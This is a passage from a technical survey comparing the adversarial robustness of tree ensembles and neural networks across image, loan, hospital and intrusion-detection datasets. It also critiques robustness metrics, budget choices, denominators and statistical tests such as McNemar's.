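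Zhang and colleagues gave the random forest and the boosted model the same number of trees and the same depth on seven of the nine datasets. The exceptions were diabetes, where the forest had 25 trees of depth 8 and the boosted model had 20 of depth 5, and ijcnn, where the forest had 100 trees and the boosted model had 60, all of depth 8. The forest results are averages over 100 test inputs, while the boosted results are averages over up to 500, or only 50 where the exact L∞ method was slow, as it was for clothing and for all ten digits.

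A more serious problem is that models of equal size can differ in accuracy. With its depth limited to 4, the forest reached only 96.3% accuracy on the digits 2 and 6. On the same task, Kantchelian and colleagues' forest, with depths up to 22, reached 99.8%, and Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted model of depth 4 reached 99.6%. Forests normally need deep trees to be accurate, and Gerlach and colleagues found that deeper forests tended to be easier to fool. Some of the shallow forest's robustness may therefore come from a depth limit that would be an unlikely choice in practice.

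Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness, however. When classifying all ten digits, the forest was right on only 90.7% of the test images and was also the less robust model. But it was the more robust model on the digits 2 and 6, which come from the same collection of images. The source of the data evidently doesn't determine which kind of ensemble is more robust.

Gerlach and colleagues tuned their ensembles separately and also got mixed results, with ordinary forests doing better on two of the three datasets shown earlier. Forests have won more of the exact comparisons so far, but boosted trees have won often enough that anyone choosing between them should measure both.

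### Defended trees and defended networks

Robust training changes how boosted trees compare with neural networks, because it moves the thresholds that made the trees so fragile on digits. Andriushchenko and Hein compared their robustly trained boosted trees with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. The networks were also trained for provable robustness. The three tasks were to classify images of digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) into ten classes each.

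They took the networks' figures from papers by Wong, Xiao, Gowal, Croce, Dvijotham and their colleagues rather than retraining the networks. Each network has a lower bound on robust error from an attack and an upper bound from a proof. For the trees, the two bounds agree to two decimal places, so their robust error is known. The last column of the table comes from comparing the trees' figure with both ends of each network's range.

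| Test | Model | Clean error (%) | Robust error (%) | Compared with the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.68 | 12.46 | |
| | Gowal and colleagues | 1.66 | 6.12 to 8.05 | More robust |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 2.67 | 7.95 to 19.32 | Undecided |
| | Wong and colleagues | 13.52 | 26.16 to 26.92 | Less robust |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.15 | 23.17 | |
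| | Croce and colleagues | 14.50 | 26.60 to 30.70 | Less robust |
| | Wong and Kolter | 21.73 | 31.63 to 34.53 | Less robust |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.46 | 74.69 | |
| | Gowal and colleagues | 50.51 | 65.23 to 67.96 | More robust |
| | Dvijotham and colleagues | 59.38 | 67.68 to 70.79 | More robust |
| | Wong and colleagues | 71.33 | 71.33 to 78.22 | Undecided |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 59.55 | 73.22 to 79.73 | Undecided |

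The comparison has no attack result for Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so the table gives the network's clean error as the lower bound.

Andriushchenko and Hein rank the models by the upper bound on robust error, and their trees beat the networks of Xiao and colleagues on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a network's upper bound can be high because the proof is loose, not only because the network is weak. The true robust error of the MNIST network could be as low as 7.95%, well below that of the trees. Ranking by the upper bound is right if the aim is a guarantee, because a guarantee has to be proven. It doesn't settle which model is harder to fool in three of these comparisons.

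The choice of networks also favoured the trees, because Andriushchenko and Hein compared them only with networks trained for provable robustness. They note that ordinary adversarial training usually gives networks better clean accuracy and more resistance to attacks, but without the proofs. They left out randomised smoothing, which certifies a model by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input, because it was competitive only at small L∞ budgets.

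On the other hand, the trees were at a disadvantage on all three tasks because each split tests a single pixel, while a convolutional network can respond to an edge or a curve wherever it appears. Andriushchenko and Hein partly made up for this by adding copies of the training images shifted by one pixel. They also let the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST trees grow to depth 30, with at least 100 training examples in each leaf.

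MNIST at ε = 0.3 probably suits trees unusually well, because neither a black nor a white pixel can cross a threshold of 0.5. Colour photographs have brightness values across the whole range, so many pixels will lie close to a tree's threshold wherever it is. That would fit the trees' weaker result on CIFAR-10, where two networks were clearly ahead. Andriushchenko and Hein instead argued from the close results that robust training restricted the networks of the time so heavily that they did little better than rules about individual pixels.

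Researchers still use two of these tests for certified networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a seven-layer convolutional network for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, among other settings. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These methods build a known Lipschitz constant into the network, so the score gives a distance within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

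The network of Gowal and colleagues already beat the trees on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2019. Certified training has improved since, so the 2019 trees are behind today's networks on both datasets. Neither of the two newer papers includes trees. On Fashion-MNIST, trees did better in the 2019 comparison, but it included only two networks.

### Loans, phishing pages and hospital patients

Trees are more common on tabular records than on images. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked nine models on three tabular datasets: 1.2 million loans, 11,430 web addresses and 91,713 intensive-care patients. The models were a random forest, XGBoost, five networks designed for tables, and two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained on many artificial tables. It receives labelled records together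 with the record to classify, and classifies it without training on the new task.

The experiments used the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) with a distance budget of 0.5. The scores are recall on the positive class, the share of unpaid loans, phishing addresses or patient deaths that the model correctly classifies. Each cell gives this percentage first without an attack, then under CAA.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Hospital |
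|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 | 95.9 / 48.3 | 49.3 / 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 | 97.4 / 16.3 | 80.4 / 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |
| VIME | 67.1 / 2.8 | 92.5 / 47.1 | 72.3 / 50.3 |
| RLN | 68.1 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 / 5.6 | 93.6 / 8.3 | 75.5 / 46.0 |
| TabNet | 67.5 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
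| TabICL | 59.6 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 30.5 |

The paper's introduction gives TabPFNv2's figure on the loans as 8.5%, slightly below the 9.0% in its table of results.

STG came first on all three datasets. The other four tabular networks did much worse on the loans, where both tree models beat them, but three of the four beat both tree models on the hospital data. RLN came last on the loans and second on the hospital data. The networks differ so much that the average of the five would be a poor guide to how any one of them performs.

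STG learns which features to use and switches off the rest. Djilani and colleagues did not investigate why STG was so robust, but it may have switched off many of the features that the attacker could change. In the loan data, the attacker can't change the fields that the lender controls, so any type of model that relies mainly on those fields would be hard to fool. One could test this explanation by training the forest and XGBoost on the features that STG selected and attacking them again.

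The trees had an easier test than the networks because CAA's gradient stage doesn't work on trees, which left only its evolutionary search, MOEVA. The two stages together can be far more effective than either alone. For example, TabTransformer's recall on the loan data was 36.9% after the gradient stage alone and 5.6% after both.

MOEVA also had not converged on the phishing data. Djilani and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations in the main test, then tried 50, 100 and 200 on the two foundation models. Going from 50 to 200 iterations cut recall on phishing by more than half but made no meaningful difference on the loan data. If the search converges as slowly on trees, the forest's 48.3% on phishing is too high.

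The forest's second place on the loan data is certainly too high. Records that Djilani and colleagues altered to fool VIME reduced the forest's recall to 6.5%, while the attack aimed at the forest itself reduced it only to 27.5%. The corresponding figures for XGBoost are 10.2% and 10.3%. If each model is ranked by its lower figure, XGBoost is ahead of the forest. None of the records altered to fool other models reduced STG's recall below 52.6%, its recall under direct attack.

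Recall also depends on a model's cut-off. The forest identified only 49.3% of the patient deaths before any attack because it predicted death less often, but it had the best overall score of the nine models on a measure that also counts false alarms. Lowering its cut-off would raise its recall both with and without an attack, but also cause more false alarms. Its second-to-last place on the hospital data may therefore reflect its cut-off as well as its robustness.

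After adversarial training, TabNet's recall without an attack was 0% on the loans and 98.4% on the hospital data, probably because it had learned to put almost every loan in the negative class and to predict death for almost every patient. Under attack, its hospital recall was 58.5%, compared with 5.5% for the undefended version. That comparison may overstate the benefit of the defence, because recall doesn't count survivors wrongly labelled as deaths.

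The foundation models had less data than the other models. Djilani and colleagues could give them at most 10,000 labelled records, while the loan dataset has 915,000 training examples. They also ran the foundation models with default settings, but searched over 100 combinations of settings for the other models. The results reflect how someone might use the models, but they don't show how the foundation models would perform with equal data and tuning.

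Adversarial training changed some networks' robustness far more than the choice of model family did. On the loan data, it raised TabTransformer's recall under attack from 5.6% to 69.9%, well above every undefended model in the table. STG's recall under attack fell from 52.6% to 13.4% because, after the training, its recall was only 16.7% even without an attack. Djilani and colleagues did not defend the forest or XGBoost, so the experiment can't show whether robust trees would do as well as the defended networks.

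### Network traffic

The clearest result in favour of trees comes from Zaro, who tested intrusion detectors on CIC-IDS2017, a collection of normal and malicious network traffic. The black-box attack SimBA, with a budget of 0.5 standard deviations, reduced the convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7%. Under the same attack, the random forest still detected 99.8% of the malicious traffic and XGBoost 99.3%.

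SimBA might have missed adversarial examples for the trees, because it tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range. If a tree ensemble's score dips only for feature values between 0.2 and 0.3, SimBA misses the dip by jumping from 0 to 0.5. Zaro therefore added a search that uses the trees' split points, but it made little difference. At a budget of 0.5, the forest detected 99.3% of the traffic under this search and XGBoost 99.2%. The exact results described earlier also show that almost no adversarial examples could have been missed at a budget of 0.2. Zaro had not expected the trees to do this well, because others had built attacks that evade them.

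*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a very different result for XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017. It subtracts the success rate of random noise from that of an optimised attack of the same size. For XGBoost, this difference peaked at 0.385, at an L∞ budget of 0.30, so the attack fooled the model on at least 38.5% of the inputs. In Zaro's test, an attack with a larger budget fooled XGBoost on less than 1%.

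The most obvious difference between the two studies is which features the attacker could change. Zaro's attacker could change only about half of them, while the attacker in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* could change every feature the models used, whether or not the result could occur in real traffic. This may not fully explain the gap in results, because the studies also prepared the data differently and Zaro used a corrected version of the dataset. Attacking one trained XGBoost model under both sets of rules would show how much of the gap comes from which features the attacker can change. If most of it does, the trees' robustness in Zaro's study depends on the attacker being unable to change the features the trees rely on.

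*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* also tested TabICL and TabPFN-2.5, a later version of TabPFN, but its main measure, the attack's success rate minus that of random noise, can't be used to rank them against XGBoost. If an attack fools model A on 60% of inputs and noise fools it on 20%, the difference is 40 points. If the rates for model B are 90% and 85%, the difference is only 5 points, even though B is clearly less robust. Something similar happened with TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, where noise fooled it nearly as often as the attack did at the larger budgets.

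The noise test is still useful because it distinguishes a model that fails only against a careful attacker from one that fails under any small disturbance. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the attack fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of inputs at a budget of 0.50, while noise fooled it on 26.1%. At a budget of 0.10, the attack's success rate was already 52 points higher than that of noise, so a fifth of the budget was enough to do most of the damage seen at 0.50.

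The random forest was the least robust model in a third study of intrusion detection, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). The one-step attack FGSM at ε = 0.01 reduced the forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%, while a convolutional network kept 95.5% and an LSTM, a network that reads its input as a sequence, kept 85.0%.

FGSM can't attack a forest directly, so the altered records for the forest probably came from another model. The forest's errors on those records still show that its robust accuracy at this budget was at most 26.8%, provided the attacker is allowed to make these changes. The networks' figures are also upper bounds, and a stronger attack than FGSM could lower them. The results are therefore better evidence that the forest is vulnerable than that the networks are robust.

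The forest's accuracy fell by more than 70 points at the smallest budget but, oddly, stayed at about the same level at budgets five and ten times as large. This could happen if many feature values lie right next to a threshold, for example if many fields are exactly 0 and the trees split just above 0. The attack would then be relying on the tiny fractional changes discussed earlier, which may not correspond to any real traffic. Adding random noise of size 0.01 to the same records would be an easy way to check. If the noise lowered accuracy by a similar amount, the forest would be vulnerable to measurement error as well as to attackers.

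### Which model came first

Some comparisons don't produce a ranking. Kazoom and colleagues' attack succeeded on at least 95% of inputs against every model, and the number of rounds it needed doesn't rank the models consistently either. On tic-tac-toe positions it took an average of 3.6 rounds against the forest and 7.3 against XGBoost, but on a dataset about balancing scales it took 6.4 against the forest and 5.6 against XGBoost. The paper also reprints results that Agarwal and Ratha published in 2021 for a black-box attack on credit-card data. That attack fooled a single decision tree on 32.4% of inputs and a deep network on 60.7%, but Agarwal and Ratha did not test a forest or boosted trees.

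Rajhans and Khawarev used different attacks on their network than on their trees, so the table below includes only their comparison between the two tree ensembles. All the models in the table were trained normally except Andriushchenko and Hein's.

| Study | Data | Norm and budget | Attack or proof | First place | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Digits 2 and 6 | Distances in L0, L1, L2 and L∞ | Exact for trees and maxout network, attack on tanh network | Both networks ahead of both tree ensembles | 100 images of two digits |
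| Zhang and colleagues | Six datasets | L2 distance | Exact | Forest on four, boosted trees on two | Accuracy not matched |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine datasets | L∞ distance | Exact | Forest on seven, boosted trees on two | Accuracy not matched |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | Proof | Network of Gowal and colleagues | Results from 2019 |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.1 | Proof | Boosted trees | Only two networks, both from 2019 or earlier |
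| Andriushchenko and Hein | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Proof | Network of Gowal and colleagues | Results from 2019 |
| Djilani and colleagues | Loans, phishing, hospital | Distance budget of 0.5, valid records only | CAA on networks, MOEVA alone on trees | STG network on all three | Recall depends on the cut-off |
| Zaro | Network traffic | L∞, 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations | SimBA on all, exact method for trees at 0.2 | Forest and XGBoost, almost level | Attacker may change only 42 of 82 features |
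| *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* | Two traffic datasets | L∞, up to 0.5 | Optimised attack and random noise | No clear ranking | Main measure subtracts the effect of noise |
| *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* | Network traffic | L∞, 0.01 | FGSM | Convolutional network, with the forest last | One-step attack on the networks |
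| Rajhans and Khawarev | Phishing | L∞, up to 0.3 standard deviations | Square Attack | Forest ahead of XGBoost | Only 150 queries per record |
| Rajhans and Khawarev | UNSW-NB15 traffic | L∞, up to 0.3 standard deviations | Square Attack | XGBoost ahead of the forest | Only 150 queries per record |
| Kazoom and colleagues | Five tabular datasets | No common limit | Label-only attack | No ranking | Attack succeeded almost everywhere |

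## Why one accuracy-under-attack number can mislead

Many of the first-place rankings in that table are based on a single perturbation budget or a single average. A different budget, type of average or set of test inputs could have changed which model ranked first.

### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robust error against the budget instead of picking one budget. For a classifier c and a chosen norm, the robustness curve is

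R(ε) = P(some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has c(x′) ≠ y)

where P is the probability over inputs x with true labels y. On a test set, R(ε) is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong either without an attack or under some change within the budget. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(ε), so robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 describes just one point on the curve.

If misclassified inputs count as having a minimal adversarial distance of 0, R(ε) is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε. A list of distances is therefore enough to draw the whole curve. For example, five inputs with distances of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30 give a clean accuracy of 80%, and robust accuracies of 60% at ε = 0.03 and 20% at ε = 0.10. Anyone who has computed exact distances for a tree ensemble can draw its curve without further robustness tests.

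Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for only one perturbation budget.

### A different winner at every budget

Risse and colleagues prove that comparing two classifiers at a few budgets doesn't establish which is more robust at other budgets. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set, and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

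A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose rule A should win at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, and rule B at 0.2 and 0.4. The input is a single number. Rule A predicts the positive class from 0 upwards, and rule B from 1 upwards. There are seven inputs:

- two negative inputs at −0.15 and two at −0.35
- one positive input at 1.05 and two at 1.25

Both rules classify all seven correctly. The negative inputs are close to A's threshold but more than 1 away from B's, so within these budgets an attacker can use them only against A. In the same way, the positive inputs are a weakness only for B. One can therefore choose the distances for each rule separately:

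| Budget | Inputs that fool A | Inputs that fool B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | A |
| 0.2 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | B |
| 0.3 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | A |
| 0.4 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | B |

The same method works for longer lists of budgets. Wherever the lead has to change between two neighbouring budgets, we add a few more inputs at a distance between those two budgets from the threshold of the rule that should fall behind. The only requirement is that the thresholds are far enough apart.

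The theorem applies to any kind of classifier. Each rule above could be a tree with one split or a network that computes x minus a constant. But the theorem shows only that such reversals are possible, and the data in the proof are artificial.

### Crossings between trained networks

Risse and colleagues also found reversals between real models. They attacked five small convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set, one trained normally and the others with different kinds of robust training. Robust-loss training minimises a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, and margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples. The table shows robust error under L∞, estimated with PGD.

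| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust-loss training | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin and adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin training for L∞ and L1 together | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. All three budgets (1/255, 4/255 and 8/255) are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so researchers who tested only one budget could have reported either result in good faith. With 10,000 test images, the gaps of 5 points at 1/255 and 11 points at 4/255 are too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen.

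The rankings of more recent networks also change with the attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten of its ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. However, it found only one pair under L∞ whose order reversed beyond the standard benchmark's budget.

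These experiments include no trees. The curves of trees and networks probably cross in some cases, because a tree ensemble's curve can rise steeply where many inputs are about equally far from a threshold. Robust training can also change the curve's shape near the training budget. Risse and colleagues noticed that the curves of two networks trained for ε = 0.1 bend at about that budget. The curve of the boosted trees trained for ε = 0.3 on the digit images could bend similarly, because a budget of 0.4 would let an attack push a black pixel past some thresholds that are out of reach at 0.3.

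Two curves can also cross under one norm and not under another. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve, by a factor that depends on the weights. In the earlier example, going from L∞ to L2 left the one-feature model's distances unchanged and multiplied the hundred-feature model's by ten. Suppose that in L∞ the one-feature model has half its inputs at a distance of 0.05 and half at 0.20, while the hundred-feature model has half at 0.010 and half at 0.015. The hundred-feature model is never more accurate under L∞. Under L2 its distances are 0.10 and 0.15, so it is more accurate than the one-feature model at a budget of 0.07 and less accurate at 0.17.

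If one model's curve lies above the other's at every budget, the choice of budget doesn't affect which model ranks higher. To save computing time, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if a short attack puts its robust accuracy below that of an established model at every budget. More queries can only lower the new model's curve. But a better attack might also lower the established model's curve, so the rejection is conclusive only if the established model's curve comes from proofs or exact distances. Such a curve can be computed for trees, so this is a useful way to compare them with a network.

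### Five summaries and five winners

Curves are awkward to rank, so researchers often reduce them to one number. Rajhans and Khawarev use the area under the accuracy curve, which they call the Robustness Index:

RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫ robust accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

These are the scores given earlier for their four security datasets, with ε_max = 0.30. Indices are comparable only if they use the same ε_max. An average over budgets can also hide a very low accuracy at the largest budget. For example, after retraining on altered records, their forest for UNSW-NB15 had an index of 0.340 under Square Attack, but its accuracy at ε = 0.30 was 7%.

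The index equals the mean minimal distance, with each distance capped at ε_max, divided by ε_max. This is because an input with distance r adds to the area only for budgets below r. Scionis and colleagues propose an index that doesn't require choosing a budget. Their index divides the area under a model's whole curve by the area for an imaginary model that has, for each input, the largest distance any tested model achieved. The divisor is the same for every model, so the ranking is the same as by mean distance. Their index gives equal weight to all budgets, including ones far larger than a real attacker would have. The choice of norm also matters, as one CIFAR-10 network ranked first of 20 under L∞ and sixteenth under L2.

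The median distance is the budget at which half of the inputs fail, so it is also a single point on the curve. A fifth summary, the accuracy lost, is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy at some budget.

In this made-up example, a different model scores best on each summary. There are 100 inputs, robust accuracy is measured at a budget of 0.10, and ε_max is 0.30.

| Model | Misclassified inputs | Distances of the other inputs |
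|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 at 0.05, 90 at 0.12 |
| B | 5 | 15 at 0.05, 80 at 0.25 |
| C | 5 | 40 at 0.05, 55 at 0.32 |
| D | 5 | 55 at 0.05, 40 at 0.80 |
| E | 40 | 60 at 0.12 |

| Model | Robust accuracy | Robustness Index | Median distance | Mean distance | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90%** | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 5 points |
| B | 80% | **0.69** | 0.25 | 0.21 | 15 points |
| C | 55% | 0.62 | **0.32** | 0.20 | 40 points |
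| D | 40% | 0.49 | 0.05 | **0.35** | 55 points |
| E | 60% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | **0 points** |

Model D has the best mean because 40 inputs are extremely hard to attack, even though a change of just over 0.05 fools it on most of the others. It would also rank first on the Robustness Index if ε_max were above 0.45. Model E loses no accuracy at this budget because it classifies only the easier inputs correctly even without an attack. If the real attacker's budget is 0.10, model A is the right choice, though it doesn't rank first on any of the other four summaries. The range of budgets should come from the threat model and stop before the distance between classes makes errors unavoidable.

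A mean can even reward a useless model. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied the mean distance that randomised smoothing can certify. They prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can score as high as one likes, given enough noisy copies of each input. In their example, half of the inputs belong to each class, and a rival model gives the right label on 90% of the noisy copies of every input:

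| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice between the same two models. Exact distances can mislead in a simpler way. A constant classifier always predicts the same class, so no change to an input from that class can fool it, and its mean distance is infinite.

The Robustness Index caps the distances, which keeps the mean finite but doesn't fully solve the problem. On a balanced dataset, a constant classifier has an index of 0.5. XGBoost scored only 0.362 under Square Attack on Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing data, which are balanced. The index therefore ranks a classifier that labels every web page as phishing as more robust than XGBoost. Reporting clean accuracy shows why this ranking is misleading, since XGBoost reaches 98.1% and the constant classifier 50%.

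### Clean accuracy and the denominator

Robust accuracy is the product of two shares:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correctly classified inputs that withstand the attack

A model can therefore have high robust accuracy because it makes few ordinary mistakes or because its correct predictions are hard to overturn. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that the area under the curve depends on clean accuracy in the same way, and conclude that it can't be compared fairly between models that start at different accuracies. That is right for measuring how much damage an attack does, but someone who relies on the model's predictions will also care about the errors it makes without an attack.

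The difference between a model's accuracy with and without an attack can also mislead. On the German credit data, Gerlach and colleagues' robustly trained Groot forest lost one point under attack and the ordinary forest lost three, but the ordinary forest was still slightly more accurate under attack.

Papers also differ in which inputs they count. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) divides by the total number of test images, as in the definition given earlier. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any label change as a successful attack, even if the original label was wrong. Göpfert and colleagues define a margin curve for label changes, which starts at zero for every model and does not depend on whether the labels are correct.

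The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a forest and a network classify 1,000 transactions, of which 200 are fraudulent. Without an attack, the forest gets 950 right and the network gets 800 right, including 780 that both get right.

| Transactions counted | Forest withstands | Network withstands |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 570 (57%) | 520 (52%) |
| Those the model itself gets right | 570 of 950 (60%) | 520 of 800 (65%) |
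| The 780 that both get right | 480 (62%) | 510 (65%) |
| The 200 frauds | 130 (65%) | 90 (45%) |

If each model is tested only on the inputs it classifies correctly, the forest is tested on 150 more transactions than the network, and these are probably harder. Testing both models only on the inputs they both get right avoids this mismatch, but it leaves out the 170 transactions that only the forest gets right. The shared set also shrinks with every model added to the comparison. On the hospital data discussed earlier, the forest recognised only 49.3% of the deaths before any attack, so a test restricted to deaths that all nine models recognised would have left out more than half of them.

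For fraud or malware, the last row is often the most relevant. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose owner worries only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Likewise, an honest customer has no reason to disguise a payment as fraud. For fraud, it therefore makes sense to report the detection rate under attack and the false-alarm rate on unchanged legitimate payments. The false-alarm rate is necessary because a model that flags every payment detects all fraud.

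The denominator can also change unintentionally, as it did when Yadav and colleagues left out invalid records. They found kernel machines more robust than a neural network on phishing and bank-marketing data but less robust on census data. However, the models in each comparison were tested on different sets of records.

### How many test inputs

Exact distances and attacks are often slow, so many studies test only a few hundred inputs. If a share p of n randomly chosen inputs withstands the attack, the 95% confidence interval for the model's robust accuracy on the whole population is roughly

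p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Test inputs | Robust accuracy of 36% | Robust accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.4 points | ±9.8 points |
| 300 | ±5.4 points | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±1.0 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many inputs. The same formula gives the widest possible interval for a Robustness Index, because the index averages one score between 0 and 1 per record. XGBoost's index of 0.362 on the phishing data came from 300 records, so its interval is at most about 0.31 to 0.42. The random forest's index of 0.793 is far outside that range.

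The confidence interval formula is unreliable close to 0% and 100%. If an attack fools a model on none of 100 inputs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true failure rate could still be about 3%. With no failures among n inputs, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

A confidence interval for accuracy under attack accounts only for the random selection of test inputs. If the attack is too weak, the measured accuracy will be too high, and testing more inputs will narrow the interval without correcting that error.

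### Paired tests on the same inputs

Suppose an attack on 300 inputs leaves a forest with 50% robust accuracy and XGBoost with 43%. If each model had faced its own random sample, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +15 points, so the forest's lead could be due to chance. But researchers normally attack both models on the same inputs, which allows a more sensitive test.

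McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends for comparing two classifiers, uses only the inputs on which the models differ. Let a be the number of inputs that only the forest withstands and b the number that only XGBoost withstands. If the models were equally robust, a and b should be about equal. The test statistic is

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

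and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The result depends on how much the two models' failures overlap:

| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both withstand the attack | 120 | 60 |
| Only the forest | 30 | 90 |
| Only XGBoost | 9 | 69 |
| Neither | 141 | 81 |
| χ² | 10.3 | 2.5 |

The forest withstands 150 attacks and XGBoost 129 in both columns. The forest's lead is significant only in the left column, where the interval for the difference is about 3 to 11 points. Readers can't run this test from the two percentages alone, so a paper should report a and b as well.

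The χ² formula is inaccurate when the models differ on only a few inputs. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to an exact binomial test when a + b is below 25. If the forest wins on eight of ten inputs where the models differ, that test gives a p-value of 0.11, so this lead could easily be luck.

McNemar's test compares the models at one budget. Running it at ten budgets and reporting the best result would make a false finding much more likely, so the main budget should be fixed in advance. For a mean distance or a whole curve, one can instead use the bootstrap, which means drawing 300 inputs from the test set with replacement, recomputing the difference between the two models on them, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both models must use the same draw each time to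 keep the comparison paired.

### Training the models again

A paired test can show that one trained forest is more robust than one trained network. Showing this for forests and networks in general also requires accounting for differences between training runs.

Certified robustness can vary greatly from one random seed to another. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each one once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

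| ε (L∞) | Average share of images with a proof | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. If the spread at ε = 0.007 is typical, averaging ten networks from each of two families would still leave an interval of about ±27 points around the difference between the two averages.

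This result looks less extreme on the robustness curve. The average falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the budget, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 along the ε axis, or a seventh of the budget. The networks differ moderately in distance, but the difference in the share of images is very large because the budget is on the steepest part of the curve. Some of the spread may also come from proofs that the verifier failed to find.

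Robustly trained networks can vary much less between runs. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), accuracy under PGD averaged 22.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. Le and Cao argue that variation between random seeds could explain the gains of 2 to 10 points in 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The warning is fair, since none of the 11 reports confidence intervals. But Le and Cao measured the variation in networks with ordinary training, so it may not apply to those papers.

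Picking the best-scoring seed isn't a reliable way to get a robust network. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. The correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on photographs of Mars's surface, where the task was to recognise frost. In that task, a network that looked robust on one half was often unremarkable on the other.

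There is less evidence about trees. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* compared large sets of single trees with nearly the same accuracy, usually more than 100,000 per dataset. The trees that did best under attack were those least like the most accurate tree. But the attack was designed for that tree, so the others may have withstood it only because they differed from it. Gerlach and colleagues found that robustness varied widely between separately tuned boosted models on fraud data.

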